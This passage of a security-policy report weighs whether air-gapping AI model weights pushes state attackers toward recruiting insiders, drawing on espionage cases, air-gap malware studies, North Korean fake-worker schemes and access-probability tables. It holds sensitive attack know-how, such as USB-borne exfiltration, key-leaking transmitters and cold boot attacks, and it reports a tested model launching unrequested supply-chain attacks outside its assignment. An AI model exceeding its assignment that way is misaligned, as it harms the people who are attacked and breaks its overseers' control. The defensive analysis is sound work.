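Cuba, with far fewer resources than Russia or China, placed spies in the US government by recruiting people early and waiting for them to get jobs with access to secrets. It recruited Velazquez in 1983, early in her graduate studies, and she introduced Montes to Cuban intelligence the next year. Montes then joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, rose to be its top analyst on Cuba and spied for about 17 years. Cuban intelligence also recruited Kendall Myers, a lecturer, and told him to look for a job with classified access. He eventually became a European analyst at the State Department. A state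 could use the same method against an AI developer by recruiting doctoral students who later apply for jobs there.

Myers mostly memorised documents or took notes, and his wife typed them up at home. That method would be useless for stealing model weights.

Recent European cases cover the years after Herbig's study ends. The Swedish Defence Research Agency examined 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe between 2008 and 2024, and Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that 47 of them had links to Russia. The most common method, according to Nordic Defence Sector, was photographing subjects ranging from parliament buildings to shipments of military equipment, and much of this requires no inside access.

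Russia has been able to hire such people quickly. *Russia's low-level agents* analyses 145 people who carried out covert work for Russia in Europe between 2022 and 2025, and describes such agents as "cheap and plentiful". A state could use them to photograph a data centre or follow its staff. These agents can't read the weights, so hiring more of them would not replace an engineer with access.

### Leakers whom no state is known to have recruited

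Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all took large amounts of classified material, but nobody has shown that a state recruited any of them. Their cases therefore don't show whether isolation makes foreign services try harder to recruit insiders. Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave his to journalists in 2013 and later settled in Russia. Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, posted his in an online chat group before his arrest in 2023.

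Herbig's study covers leaks and profiles eight leakers, including Manning and Snowden. Even if she counted all eight as volunteers in the latest group, removing them would lower the volunteers' share only from 59% to 53%. Most of the volunteers in her figures therefore tried to help a foreign government or group rather than inform the public.

The leakers are better evidence of how data can leave an isolated network. Manning copied files onto rewritable discs at work and carried them out. Each disc holds about 700 megabytes, so Kimi K3's weights would fill 8,000 of them. A modern hard drive removes that difficulty, so a defender who allows unapproved drives on the isolated network is relying on the loyalty of everyone who works there.

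An employee could also leak a model's weights publicly in protest, and every state could then download them without running an operation. Personnel security has to cover this possibility even if no foreign service ever approaches the staff.

### How malware has crossed air gaps

Many of the people who have carried data across air gaps for foreign hackers did not know they were doing it, whereas Manning knew what was on the discs.

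The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known malware frameworks built to attack air-gapped networks. It counted as a framework any set of malicious programs that work together to pass information secretly between the isolated system and the attacker. The frameworks covered about 15 years, and all were made for espionage by well-resourced, persistent groups of the kind that usually work for states.

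Every framework used USB drives to get data across the gap. ESET divides them into two types:

- **Connected frameworks**, which are the majority. The attackers infect a computer that is online and wait for someone to plug in a USB drive. The malware copies itself to the drive, and that person carries it to the isolated side. The attackers can do their part from another country.
- **Offline frameworks**, which are rarer. No online computer is involved. The design implies that an operator or collaborator on site prepares the drive, runs the program and collects the stolen files.

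In most of the known frameworks, the carrier was probably an employee simply moving files between computers. ESET infers this from how the malware works, because researchers can examine a program but seldom learn who plugged in the drive.

Although these attacks count as human-enabled access, the attacker doesn't have to recruit anyone. Isolation changed what the hackers had to build, but they may still have done the work themselves. A developer that looked only for suspicious approaches to its staff would miss this shift.

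The most detailed recent example comes from ESET's 2024 report on a group called GoldenJackal. The group attacked air-gapped systems at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from 2019, and at a government organisation in a European Union country between 2022 and 2024. ESET could not link the group to a particular state or find out how it first got into either network. ESET also had to infer some of the programs involved from later attacks.

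At the embassy, the malware relied on the same unsuspecting person carrying a USB drive between an online computer and an isolated one several times. It first copied itself from the online computer to the drive, probably disguised as a folder the user would recognise. When the user opened the folder on the isolated computer, the malware ran and saved a description of that computer to the drive. When the user plugged the drive back into the online computer, that computer sent the description to the attackers and received new programs. The user then had to take the drive to the isolated computer again before those programs could run, and bring it back once more before the attackers could receive any stolen files.

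Attacking an air-gapped computer is slower and more expensive than attacking a connected one. ESET considered it unusual that one group had built two separate toolsets to do this in five years. About half of the 17 earlier frameworks could only bring data out, so the attackers could not send the malware new instructions once it was inside.

The method suits documents much better than model weights. If malware could hide ten gigabytes on a USB drive, and somebody carried the drive back from the isolated side every working day, copying Kimi K3's weights would take 560 trips, or more than two years, while an encryption key would fit on the first trip. The large drives that developers would use for bulk transfers under the SL5 draft standard are more dangerous, because they have to be big enough for the weights and somebody has to carry them across the gap anyway.

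Some of the weaknesses are also avoidable. More than three-quarters of the frameworks relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows opening a drive's contents automatically. All 17 attacked Windows, whereas developers mostly train models on Linux machines. A state could write new malware for Linux, but it couldn't reuse these tested tools. ESET found no confirmed case in which attackers crossed an air gap using radio signals, sound or similar leaks, although researchers have demonstrated many such methods in laboratories. A developer with a limited budget should therefore strictly control removable drives before shielding walls against such leaks.

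One of the 17, a malicious program called Agent.BTZ, complicates the comparison between classified and unclassified networks. In 2008 it spread from a USB drive to isolated, classified American military networks. No evidence has emerged that the person who plugged in the drive was a spy. Some experts attribute the program to Turla, a Russian hacking group, but others are not convinced.

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, may have reached the plant through both a recruit and unwitting contractors. The United States and Israel apparently built it, although Herbig notes that Washington declined to acknowledge this. Journalists reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get an early version into the plant. Later versions first infected several Iranian companies, including suppliers of industrial control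 equipment, and probably reached Natanz with contractors who didn't know they were carrying anything. The engineer's story rests largely on unnamed officials, and accounts differ on who he was, how he delivered the code and whether he understood its purpose. Herbig writes that the damage caused a delay of several years, but other estimates are much shorter. If the reports are right, the attackers started with a recruit and later managed without one, the opposite of the shift toward insiders that a simple theory of displacement would predict. Their task was also easier than stealing model weights, because they only had to get a small program into the plant and didn't need to get a large amount of data out.

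### What the public record leaves out

Spies often end up in court, where the public can learn what they did, and when hackers steal personal data from an unclassified system, the agency normally has to tell the people affected. But a government that discovers hackers on a classified network has strong reasons to keep quiet. The Pentagon, for example, did not officially confirm the 2008 infection until 2010.

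These habits could create much of the pattern in the table of cases. Suppose foreign states obtain classified information ten times through people and ten times over a network. If half the spies stand trial and only one network breach becomes public, people account for five of the six known cases, or 83%, when their true share is half. Failed remote attempts are even less visible. A state may have spent years attacking a classified network before it gave up or turned to recruitment, a sequence that would demonstrate displacement.

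Security companies also have trouble detecting malware on isolated computers. ESET learns about new malware largely from customers' computers that report to it over the internet, which isolated computers don't do. Three of the 17 frameworks became known only through Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents, and ESET had found no sample of any of them in use. If researchers normally discovered half of all such tools, they would miss all three about one time in eight. Three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they suggest that many frameworks remain unknown.

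Discovery dates can mislead for the same reason. Several of the frameworks had been active for years before anyone noticed them, so the discovery of four in 2020 may reflect better detection or luck rather than the growing interest in isolated systems that SecurityWeek took it to prove.

The PERSEREC and ESET studies also can't be combined to estimate how often carriers are unwitting, because each omits most of the carriers that the other would count. The PERSEREC study covers people who could be accused of a crime, which leaves out the embassy employee with an infected USB drive. The ESET study leaves out a witting insider who copies files to a drive, because he needs no malware.

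A final difficulty is that states used spies long before they had networks to hack. Herbig asks whether foreign governments will still need spies once they can take secrets directly from adversaries' computers. If hacking makes spies less necessary, blocking it should make them more necessary again, which is the displacement argument.

Her counts offer little support for the first half. Twenty-eight of the Americans in her study began spying in the 1990s and 32 in the 2000s, while hacking became far easier. The wider definition of espionage may have hidden a fall in traditional spying, and perhaps only unclassified networks became easier to steal from. Many spies are also discovered very late. Velazquez started in 1983, and her indictment became public in 2013. With a similar delay, an insider a state recruited today in response to isolation might not appear in such a study until the 2050s.

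## What human operations cost the attacker

One assumption in the model of attacker choice was that a human-enabled operation takes fewer resources to run than a hack, but that the state loses more if the operation is exposed. States don't publish budgets for this work, so most of the evidence comes from operations that went wrong. Court filings and one unusually open government briefing give some idea of how much money, time and trained staff human-enabled operations actually take.

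### The Hague, April 2018

The best-documented failure of a close-access operation happened in a hotel car park in the Netherlands. The target was the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the international ban on chemical weapons. It was investigating the poisoning in Britain of Sergei Skripal, a former officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

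The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* describes how four GRU officers flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports on 10 April, and how an assistant from the Russian embassy escorted them through the airport. Dutch military intelligence noticed them the next day during routine counterintelligence work. With help from a partner service, it worked out that they were preparing a close-access operation against the OPCW.

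On Friday 13 April the officers parked a rented Citroën beside the OPCW's headquarters, with the boot facing the building. The boot held equipment for breaking into the OPCW's Wi-Fi and intercepting users' log-in details, with an antenna hidden under a jacket. The Dutch service interrupted the operation at a quarter to five, while the equipment was running, and expelled all four men that day.

The officers left the equipment behind. One of them also had a backpack with more antennas, signal repeaters and a "Wi-Fi pineapple", a device that can imitate a trusted wireless network. The team carried many phones, and *The Evolution of Russian Physical-Cyber Espionage*, a blog post by the security company Trellix, reports that they also had €20,000 and $20,000 in cash. The men had been careful to dump their rubbish away from the hotel, but their belongings still revealed a great deal.

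| What the Dutch found | What it revealed |
|---|---|
| A taxi receipt | A ride to the Moscow airport from a street behind a GRU barracks |
| Phone logs | First use on 9 April, near the phone mast closest to the same barracks |
| A photo on a laptop | One officer's presence at the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro |
| Laptop logs | His visits to Lausanne in September 2016 and Kuala Lumpur in December 2017 |
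| Train tickets and web searches | A plan to go on to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez did work for the OPCW |

The officer had been in a Kuala Lumpur district where many of the agencies investigating the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 had their offices. One failed operation therefore exposed several earlier ones and prevented another.

The Dutch government published the men's names and photographs in October 2018. The same day, American prosecutors announced charges against them and three GRU hackers. DutchNews.nl's *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018) quotes a Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman dismissing the Dutch account as "big fantasies".

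None of the four went to prison. Russia's main loss was probably their ability to travel. According to TechTarget, Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, said at the time that officers who had worked against well-defended targets abroad could no longer do so. They could still work from Russia, though, and Trellix says that one of them, Evgenii Serebriakov, later took charge of another GRU hacking unit.

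### Why the officers had to travel

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, prosecutors allege that a GRU hacking unit first tried to get in remotely with deceptive emails. They say it sent officers abroad when those emails failed to capture passwords, or when the accounts they opened didn't give access to the information the GRU wanted.

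In Rio, two officers targeted Wi-Fi networks that anti-doping officials used. They captured an Olympic official's password, which gave access to an account in the World Anti-Doping Agency's database. In Lausanne, the same two men broke into a hotel's Wi-Fi the day after they arrived and reached the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official. Colleagues elsewhere then used his stolen password to enter his organisation's network in Canada.

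If the allegations are true, they are among the clearest public evidence of displacement by a state, because the GRU moved to a harder method against the same targets after an easier one failed. But the charges have not gone to trial, and for Rio the prosecutors say only that this failure was "likely" the reason for the move. The obstacle was also much weaker than an air gap, since the hackers had simply failed to steal a password. The GRU responded by moving its own hackers closer, and prosecutors don't allege that it recruited anyone inside the organisations it was attacking.

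Serebriakov made at least four such trips, and the authorities stopped only the last. This doesn't imply a one-in-four risk of exposure, because investigators learned about some of the earlier trips from what he was carrying on the last, and a team that nobody caught would not appear in the count.

### Reaching the Wi-Fi through a neighbour

The same group later found a way to use a target's Wi-Fi without sending anyone there. The target was an organisation in Washington, D.C., with staff who worked on Ukraine. Volexity, an American security company, discovered the intrusion in early 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, and published its findings in 2024.

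TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024) describes how hackers guessed three employees' passwords. The passwords weren't enough to log in to the organisation's internet services, which also required a second proof of identity. The office Wi-Fi required only a password, but the hackers were thousands of miles out of range.

They got around this by breaking into other organisations in nearby buildings. They found a computer at one of these organisations that had both a wired connection and a Wi-Fi adapter, controlled it over the internet, and used its adapter to join the target's Wi-Fi across the street.

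Volexity removed the hackers, who came back about a month later through the guest Wi-Fi. The hacked organisation believed the guest network was completely separate from the one holding its valuable data, but one computer was connected to both. An AI developer that relies on segmentation could make the same mistake.

SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* reports that Volexity called the attack in effect a close-access operation in which "the risk of being physically identified or detained has been removed". This suggests that the GRU wanted to avoid that risk after losing a travelling team in 2018. By 2022, its hackers could do similar work from home.

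Trellix says the loss of the team forced Russia to adapt. The timing fits, but nobody has published evidence of how the GRU made the decision. The hackers may have noticed that the Wi-Fi lacked a second check. They may also have used this method before 2018 without anyone detecting it. Trellix knows of no later Russian use of the technique, which it attributes partly to the planning required. If a lack of travelling officers were the main reason for the change, one might expect more cases.

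A third way to get close to a network is to pay someone local. In 2025 Dutch police arrested two 17-year-olds, one of whom had reportedly carried a device for mapping Wi-Fi networks past the offices of Europol, Eurojust and the Canadian embassy in The Hague. Dutch media said that a pro-Russian hacker had contacted them on Telegram, but prosecutors declined to confirm any Russian link, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Dutch Authorities Arrest Teens in Foreign Interference Case*. In *The Cyberespionage Gig Economy*, Uren (2025) doubts that teenagers can replace skilled hackers but notes that they are cheaper, put the state at less risk and can do some of the preparation.

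None of these methods would work against a weight enclave that had no Wi-Fi. But they show that the cost of a human-enabled operation varies, and that a state can lower it by replacing an officer with a hacked computer or a hired amateur.

### Xu Yanjun and the risk of running a source

Twelve days before the Dutch service stopped the Russians, Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. He had come to meet someone he believed was his source inside GE Aviation, an American aircraft engine maker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes how he worked.

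From at least 2013, Xu targeted employees of leading aviation companies, using false names, front companies and universities. Typically, someone invited an employee to give a talk at a Chinese university and offered paid travel and a stipend. While Xu's colleagues took the guest to dinner, others copied the files on the guest's computer in the hotel room.

In March 2017 a GE Aviation engineer in Cincinnati received one of these invitations, and that May the engineer travelled to China and met Xu. After the trip the FBI took over the engineer's side of the correspondence. In January 2018 Xu asked for technical specifications, and the engineer, with GE's cooperation, sent him a two-page document. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer and suggested meeting in Europe. Xu arrived in Belgium on 1 April with cash and photographs of the engineer.

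After more than a year of work, this operation produced two pages that GE and the FBI had chosen to release. It also exposed much more, because Xu backed up his phone online. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by ThePrint, the backup contained a detailed Chinese government form that helped the FBI confirm he was an intelligence officer.

Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. He was sentenced to 20 years in November 2022, and an appeals court upheld the sentence, but he served less than seven years, counting from his arrest. In November 2024 President Biden granted clemency to him and to Ji Chaoqun, one of his agents, in a prisoner exchange (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*). China released three imprisoned Americans in return. A state that can arrest foreigners at home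 can therefore recover some of what it loses when another country catches its officers, which makes using them less risky.

Ji's case shows how long placement can take. Xu registered him as an agent in January 2014, while he was a student in Chicago, and gave him the names of at least nine people to research as possible recruits. In May 2016 Ji joined the US Army through a programme for foreigners with useful skills. He planned to become a citizen and then obtain a top-secret clearance, but he told an undercover FBI agent about his access.

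Xu's earlier operation against a French engine maker initially went better. He recruited insiders at the company's factory in China, and in 2013 he had one of them plant malware on the computer of a French employee who often visited, hoping to use it to get into the company's network in France. Xu could direct this operation without leaving China, where the French police couldn't arrest him. How difficult and risky it is to recruit someone from an AI developer may therefore depend on where its staff travel and what they take with them, as well as on security at the site.

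### How remote and human operations compare

The table compares typical operations by a leading state. The cases above support parts of it but are too few to give reliable averages.

| | Remote intrusion | Human operation abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Salaries, software flaws and servers, which can serve many targets | Travel, equipment and payments, mostly for one target |
| Preparation | Days to months, or longer for a new air-gap tool | Days for a Wi-Fi team, often years for a source with access |
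| Scarce staff | Skilled hackers, who can keep working after exposure | Officers who can still travel and who know how to recruit |
| Reliability | The intruder copies files directly, though the files may be decoys | The source may lie, stop cooperating or be working with the police |
| Chance of exposure | Defenders often find the intrusion but not the person | Every meeting creates a chance of surveillance or arrest |
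| Consequences | Lost tools and access, and charges against people who stay at home | Expulsion or prison, and the exposure of other operations |

Attackers who work remotely can still be identified. In 2018 the United States charged seven Russians by name, three of whom had worked mainly from Russia.

Checking that a source has handed over the real thing is an unusual problem in weight theft. Xu corresponded for months with FBI agents who were posing as his source, and from China he had no easy way to check a document about an unfamiliar engine part. A state can test stolen weights by running them and, if the model is public, comparing the answers with those from the developer's own service. If the model is unreleased, the state has nothing to compare the answers with. A developer that discovered a recruiter might therefore pass on a weaker model, or one with a hidden flaw, and the state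 might take some time to notice.

### What makes people cheaper to recruit

Most of the effort and risk in Xu's method came from finding a stranger, winning his trust and meeting him abroad. When a spy volunteers, as most of those in Herbig's study did, the state avoids most of that work. It doesn't need to spend a year looking for him and only has to decide whether his offer is genuine, which is still risky because he may be an undercover agent.

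Recruiting people through their beliefs can also save money. Fuchs and Hall helped the Soviet Union because they sympathised with it, and a pay rise from another employer could not have changed their minds. An employee of an AI developer might come to think that one company or country shouldn't control a powerful model. A recruiter could encourage that belief at little cost by running a fake transparency campaign.

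Pressure on an engineer's relatives changes the attacker's risk more than its spending. If the engineer's parents live in the attacking state, its officers can threaten them, or offer them medical care or a business licence, without entering the developer's country. If the engineer reports the approach, the developer's government may learn about it but can't arrest the officers. The attacking state may still lose the engineer's cooperation, and a coerced source can be unreliable because he has reason to escape as soon as his family is safe.

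A state can also make many inexpensive approaches and accept that most will fail. Uren recounts how a criminal gang offered Joe Tidy, a BBC reporter, 25% of any ransom if he helped it get into the BBC's systems. Tidy wrote a story about the offer, but the gang was anonymous and lost almost nothing. A state that made the same offer to fifty engineers at one developer would probably alert the whole company, so this tactic works better against large organisations with many interchangeable employees than against a small team with access to weights.

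### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea places insiders at a profit. Its nationals get remote technology jobs at Western companies under stolen or bought identities. Paid helpers in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them running in home "laptop farms", so a worker in China or Russia appears to log in from New York or Texas.

The table shows three recent cases described in *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (Help Net Security, 2026), *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* (ITPro), and *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026).

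| American helpers | Companies affected | Revenue | Known payments to helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, sentenced in April 2026 | More than 100 | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000, shared with others |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, sentenced in May 2026 | Nearly 70 | More than $1.2 million | $89,000 to Prince |
| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena, charged in October 2026 | About 70 | More than $3 million | Not stated |

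In the Wang case, the helpers cost less than $7,000 for each company the workers got into, while the average company paid out up to $50,000. In the cost formula, c would be negative because the victim pays the attacker's staff. The risk of arrest also falls mainly on the American helpers. Kejia Wang received nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang nearly eight.

The scheme has continued despite years of arrests. American authorities raided nearly 30 laptop farms in 2025. In September 2026 they searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The US Treasury says that six of the workers it sanctioned in October 2026 had together earned at least $750,000 since 2025 (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). That is an average of about $125,000 each.

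Most of these workers take the jobs to earn money, but the jobs also give them access to their employers' systems. In early 2024 someone working through the Wangs' scheme accessed an American defence contractor's systems over several weeks and obtained export-controlled technical data. A state that wanted model weights could use the same method to place a remote engineer at a developer whose staff could access the weights from home.

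Requiring people to be physically present in a weight enclave would block the easier approach, in which a remote worker connects through a laptop in someone else's house. The state would have to find a person who can pass the interviews, do the job on site and carry out the theft, and that person could be arrested. Placing them would then be about as difficult and risky as using any other insider.

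The requirement wouldn't stop every variant. The FBI says that North Korea now pays Americans to sit interviews, appear on camera and give fingerprints or urine samples in a worker's name, and that it also wants identities that would qualify for jobs needing a security clearance. The state programme changed its methods in response to tougher checks by employers, but kept the same goal. So far the helpers mostly perform short tasks, which is much easier than holding down a specialist job for months. But an attacker might only need someone in a less skilled on-site job, such as cleaning or moving equipment.

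A rule requiring physical presence also protects only the systems it covers. A fake employee in a remote office job could still collect personnel files that help the attacker recruit insiders.

### Whether high pay makes bribery dearer

Employees at leading AI companies can earn very large salaries and hold shares worth even more. The risk of losing both gives them reason to demand a larger bribe. The bribe has to be at least the chance of getting caught multiplied by the value of everything the employee would lose, including their freedom.

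Suppose an engineer has $10 million in shares that he would lose if fired, and he expects a 20% chance of getting caught. The shares add $2 million to the smallest bribe he should accept. In the model's first example, where the weights are worth $100 million, this would cut the net value of the human-enabled route from $9 million to $7 million. The state would still try, and the extra cost would matter even less if the weights were worth more.

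Equity may also help because a rich employee is less likely to have debts that a recruiter can exploit, and may feel more loyal to a company he partly owns. The effect weakens once he has sold his shares or expects them to become worthless. Equity also does nothing to stop people who act from conviction or fear.

High pay for researchers doesn't stop an attacker from bribing someone else. The attacker only has to bribe the cheapest person with enough access, who may be a contractor's technician with no shares. A $1 million bribe is 20 years' income for someone earning $50,000, but only one year's for someone earning $1 million. Smirnov stole uranium in the hope of making $500. Extending equity and good pay to guards and maintenance staff might therefore raise the cost of bribery more than another bonus for researchers would.

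### How AI changes the price of hacking

AI systems became much better at hacking in 2026, which makes remote intrusion cheaper. In September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked the models to carry out these attacks, so the results depend on both how often each model attempted one and how skilled it was.

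If a network path to the weights remains, easier hacking could reverse a shift towards people. In the model's first example, isolation left hacking with a net value of −7, against 9 for the human-enabled route. Suppose the developer has used segmentation, and AI tools raise the chance of a successful hack from 5% to 16% and halve the total cost from 12 to 6. Hacking is now worth 16 − 6 = 10, more than the human-enabled route, so the state goes back to it. The developer could then see fewer approaches to its staff even if its vetting had not improved.

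AI is much less useful to a remote thief when the network has no path out. It can help get malicious code into the isolated network, but better hacking can't raise a hardware cap on outbound data. The state still needs someone to move a drive, unless it can find a connection the developer overlooked. AI may make those connections easier to find, so a nearly complete air gap could lose much of its value as hacking improves.

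AI also makes the early stages of human operations easier. ITPro describes North Korean workers using voice-changing software in interviews and face-swapping tools for identity documents, and the Treasury says that one North Korean company has helped its workers use AI to get hired. Similar tools could search thousands of employees' public posts for signs of debt or resentment and write a convincing first message to each employee. They can't yet replace the person who removes a drive from a locked room. If the air gap is complete, AI makes insiders easier to find while remote theft remains very difficult, so attackers have more reason to use people.

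### Would the costs deter a determined state?

People who expect isolation to deter states can point to the damage done when human operations fail. In one afternoon, four officers lost their usefulness abroad. Xu obtained two pages about an engine and exposed years of Chinese methods to American prosecutors. But Russia and China kept spying afterwards, which gives others reason to doubt that isolation would deter them.

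The formula can be used to estimate how large the penalty would have to be. Suppose a human-enabled operation costs $5 million, with a 20% chance of success and a 30% chance of exposure. If the weights are worth $100 million, the state should give up once exposure would cost it more than $50 million. If they are worth $1 billion, that threshold rises to $650 million. The cash and equipment that Russia lost in The Hague were worth far less than either threshold, and even the loss of a trained team probably falls well short of the higher one. Only severe sanctions or a comparable penalty, such as losing access to advanced chips, would be likely to deter a state that valued the weights at $1 billion. The victim's government would have to make a political decision about whether to impose such a penalty for a theft it might struggle to prove, and the attacking state has to predict that decision.

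Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Xu's approach to GE took more than a year, and Ji still had no top-secret clearance more than two years after Xu registered him. A model can lose its lead in less time than that. A state that starts looking for an insider only after a developer has trained a model worth stealing may get the weights too late for them to matter.

A state with enough foresight can avoid this by recruiting before it knows which model it wants, much as Cuba did with Ana Montes. A recruit who stays at a developer for ten years may have access to a series of models, which spreads the cost of recruiting him over all of them. The shortage of suitable people and officers limits how many developers such a state can cover at once, but a developer at the top of its list should expect it to try.

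## What an isolated site changes for insiders, maintainers and hardware

Isolation changes what a recruit can do at work, and therefore how useful that person is to a state. Neither employees nor hackers can send data out over the network, fewer people can reach the weights, and visitors need an escort. But people also have to carry across the boundary much of what a connected data centre would send over a cable.

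### A capped line and a pocket-sized drive

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Suppose hardware caps the line out of the enclave holding them at one megabit a second. Sending the weights out would then take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, even if the thief had the whole line and nobody noticed.

The weights fit on a 2-terabyte solid-state drive small enough for a shirt pocket. Copying them at one gigabyte a second takes about 33 minutes. Someone who carries the drive out within a day moves data 185 times as fast as the capped line.

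Without the cap, the drive would give a thief little advantage, because an open line of ten gigabits a second could send the weights abroad in 27 minutes. The cap removes that option, so a state that still wants the weights has more reason to seek physical custody of something that holds them.

The 185-day figure is also too reassuring. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is cut to 4 bits, so a thief could copy only those bits. Many large models also consist of separate "expert" parts, and RAND thinks even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size.

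| What the thief takes | Size | Time at one megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 185 days |
| All the weights at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 46 days |
| A tenth of the full size | 0.2 TB | 19 days |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits | 0.125 TB | 12 days |

A developer can respond with a lower cap. One of RAND's examples limits total output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. For this model, that is 20 gigabytes a year, or about five kilobits a second, which is still enough for roughly 100 English words a second. Even the smallest theft in the table would then take more than six years. But an output cap does not slow the theft of weights on a physical drive, and a smaller copy is easier to hide, since half a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

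The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it. They may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different kinds of work. Reading a model's answers takes little bandwidth, but a researcher who studies its internals may want to export huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving data-heavy work inside the enclave and sending out only the results, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

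### Drives, parcels and spare parts

A thief may bring a drive into the enclave to copy the weights, or intercept a drive that the developer is shipping. Encryption protects only the shipped drive, because an insider who can read the weights can make an unencrypted copy.

RAND suggests that researchers who need unrestricted access to the weights work in a room set up to prevent unauthorised copying. The computers there would have no outside network connection, no working USB ports and no Bluetooth, and guards would make sure that no storage device enters or leaves. RAND concedes that these checks may get harder as people carry more digital technology. Anyone who legitimately needs to copy the full weights would need approval each time from several people, including a senior executive.

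Thiergart and colleagues require a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, at every entrance. A mantrap stops an intruder from following an employee in, but it doesn't detect a memory card in the employee's shoe. To find one, the developer would have to search everyone who leaves.

The weak point of an encrypted drive in transit is the key. A hidden transmitter sending one bit a second could leak a 256-bit key in about four minutes. A state could therefore plant a component that leaks the key and pay a courier to hand over the drive for an hour. The drive would still arrive on time, so its delivery wouldn't rule out copying.

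The draft standard makes the first half of this plan difficult. The AI chips (accelerators) must store their keys where the host computer can't read them, and the racks need shielding that cuts radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The standard covers the second half in much less detail. Bulk transfers must use encrypted media "with appropriate physical safeguards", which could mean anything from a locked case to an armed escort.

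Version 0.1 also has no chapter on protecting storage media or on maintenance, although the US government catalogue of controls it builds on covers both. It starts with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, on the expectation that existing high-security rules will supply most of the rest. That order is sensible for a first draft, but an isolated developer needs stricter media rules than an ordinary secure site because the cap leads it to put its most valuable data on drives.

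Repairs create another flow of hardware. An enclave with 10,000 storage drives and a 1% annual failure rate would need to replace a hundred drives a year, and some of the failed ones may still hold readable data. Manufacturers often want failed parts back under warranty, which would give an outside firm custody of them. A careful developer would destroy the drives on site and pay for new ones. Working memory loses its contents without power, but not instantly. RAND describes "cold boot" attacks, in which someone freezes memory chips with liquid nitrogen and recovers what remains, including encryption keys.

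Maintenance can also reopen the network route. Many classified US networks run automatic tests to check whether anything inside can reach the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred on such networks about 300 times a year. RAND's SL5 benchmark therefore forbids connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

### How many people can reach the weights

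If each of n people has an independent chance p of becoming a recruit, the chance that the state gets at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses an illustrative p of 0.5%. The three smaller groups come from RAND's benchmark for SL3, which would let 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 people use an isolated network with direct access to the weights, and 20 people make copies.

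| People with access | Chance of at least one recruit | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 92% | 71% |
| 100 | 39% | 9% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.45% |

Cutting access from 500 people to 20 reduces the state's chance of recruiting at least one of them by about nine-tenths. If stealing the weights also takes two people acting together, the state's chance of recruiting enough people falls to 0.45%. A two-person rule alone achieves much less, because the state would still have a 71% chance of recruiting at least two of the 500 people.

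Nobody knows the value of p, the chance that any one person is recruited, and the cases in Herbig's study suggest a much lower value for volunteers. If p is 0.05%, the chance of at least one recruit is 22% among 500 people and 1% among 20, so cutting the number of people still removes most of the risk.

A more serious problem is that p may not stay the same. A state that spread its recruiters over 500 people can give each of the remaining 20 up to 25 times as much attention. If p rose from 0.5% to about 12%, a roughly 24-fold increase, the chance of at least one recruit would be back at 92%. Such a large rise is unlikely, because the tenth approach to a loyal engineer probably achieves less than the first. But a smaller rise could still remove part of the benefit, and this would be a clear case of displacement, with the same service working harder on fewer people. A group of 20 is also easier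 to identify, though the developer can look after 20 people much better than 500. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes personal protection for staff who handle sensitive material.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the developer aggressively reduces the number of people with access, for example to the "low tens". Others thought this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The calculation supports reducing access, but it leaves out what the developer loses when hundreds of researchers can't work freely with their own model.

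RAND's compromise is to let more people use the weights through interfaces that make copying difficult. In one version, at most 50 researcher accounts may each take out a gigabyte of data a month. One dishonest researcher would need over 160 years to remove 2 terabytes. All 50 together would need 40 months, or ten months for a 4-bit copy. With limits like these, the number of people who can use the model matters less than the number who can bypass the interface.

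### Recruits who know each other

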